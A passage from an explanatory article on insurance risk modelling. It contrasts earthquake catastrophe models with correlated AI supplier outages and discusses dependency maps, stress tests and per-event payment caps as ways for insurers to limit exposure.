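Earthquake models also multiply uncertain estimates: how often each fault produces an earthquake of a given size, how strongly the ground shakes at each address, how much damage this does to each type of building, and how much of the loss the insurer pays. But physics and long records constrain these estimates.

In most regions, the number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude M roughly follows

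log₁₀ N = a − bM,

where a depends on the region and the period, and b is close to 1. A region with 100 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in a century can therefore expect about ten of magnitude 6 or more and one of magnitude 7 or more. Geologists can also dig across a fault and date earthquakes from thousands of years ago. Shaking weakens with distance, so an insurer can reduce its risk by covering buildings in several regions.

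No similar law connects a chatbot's everyday mistakes with a failure of every copy. Daily counts like those from Parametrix might eventually reveal a pattern for outages, but suppliers can change their software every week, whereas a geological fault changes little over centuries. Distance doesn't limit the spread of a failure either, because one update can reach every continent within minutes.

Earthquake models can still be badly wrong. Japan's official hazard maps did not include an earthquake as large as the magnitude 9 one that struck off its north-east coast in 2011. Experts missed it despite having centuries of records, so a probability for a global AI failure, which has no comparable record, deserves much less trust.

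### Dependency maps and stress tests

An insurer can prepare for a shared failure without knowing its probability. It can map which suppliers each customer relies on, then run a stress test that assumes one supplier fails and check whether it could pay the claims. In the invented portfolio, the map would show 10,000 firms relying on one supplier, and the test would show that the insurer would owe $10 billion if that supplier failed. The insurer could then limit its payment for that supplier's failures to $100,000 per firm, which would cap the total at $1 billion whether the event happens once a century or once in 10,000 years. Parametrix recommends mapping because insurers have little influence over how suppliers release their software.

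The map has to show how each company uses a supplier's product, as well as which suppliers it uses. More than half of the Fortune 500 used CrowdStrike, but the outage disrupted only about a quarter of them. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what for. A company that uses it to draft emails would barely notice an outage, while one that uses it to approve payments might have to stop work. Insurers can ask companies how they use it, but the answers may be wrong or soon out of date.

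The main objection to maps and stress tests is that they cover only events someone has imagined. An insurer that listed every AI company's cloud provider could easily have left out Irregular, the testing contractor that four of those companies shared. Broader scenarios help a little. A scenario in which a supplier is unavailable for three days, for whatever reason, covers a fire, a cyberattack and a government order. But its designers still need to know that the supplier matters, and it leaves out a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers.

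An insurer can also work backward from a $10 billion loss to its possible causes, which may reveal dependencies that aren't on the map. As a last resort, it can cap its total payment for any one event, including events nobody has thought of. Policyholders would then bear the rest of the loss, and the contract would have to define what counts as one event, which Irregular and its critics couldn't agree on.
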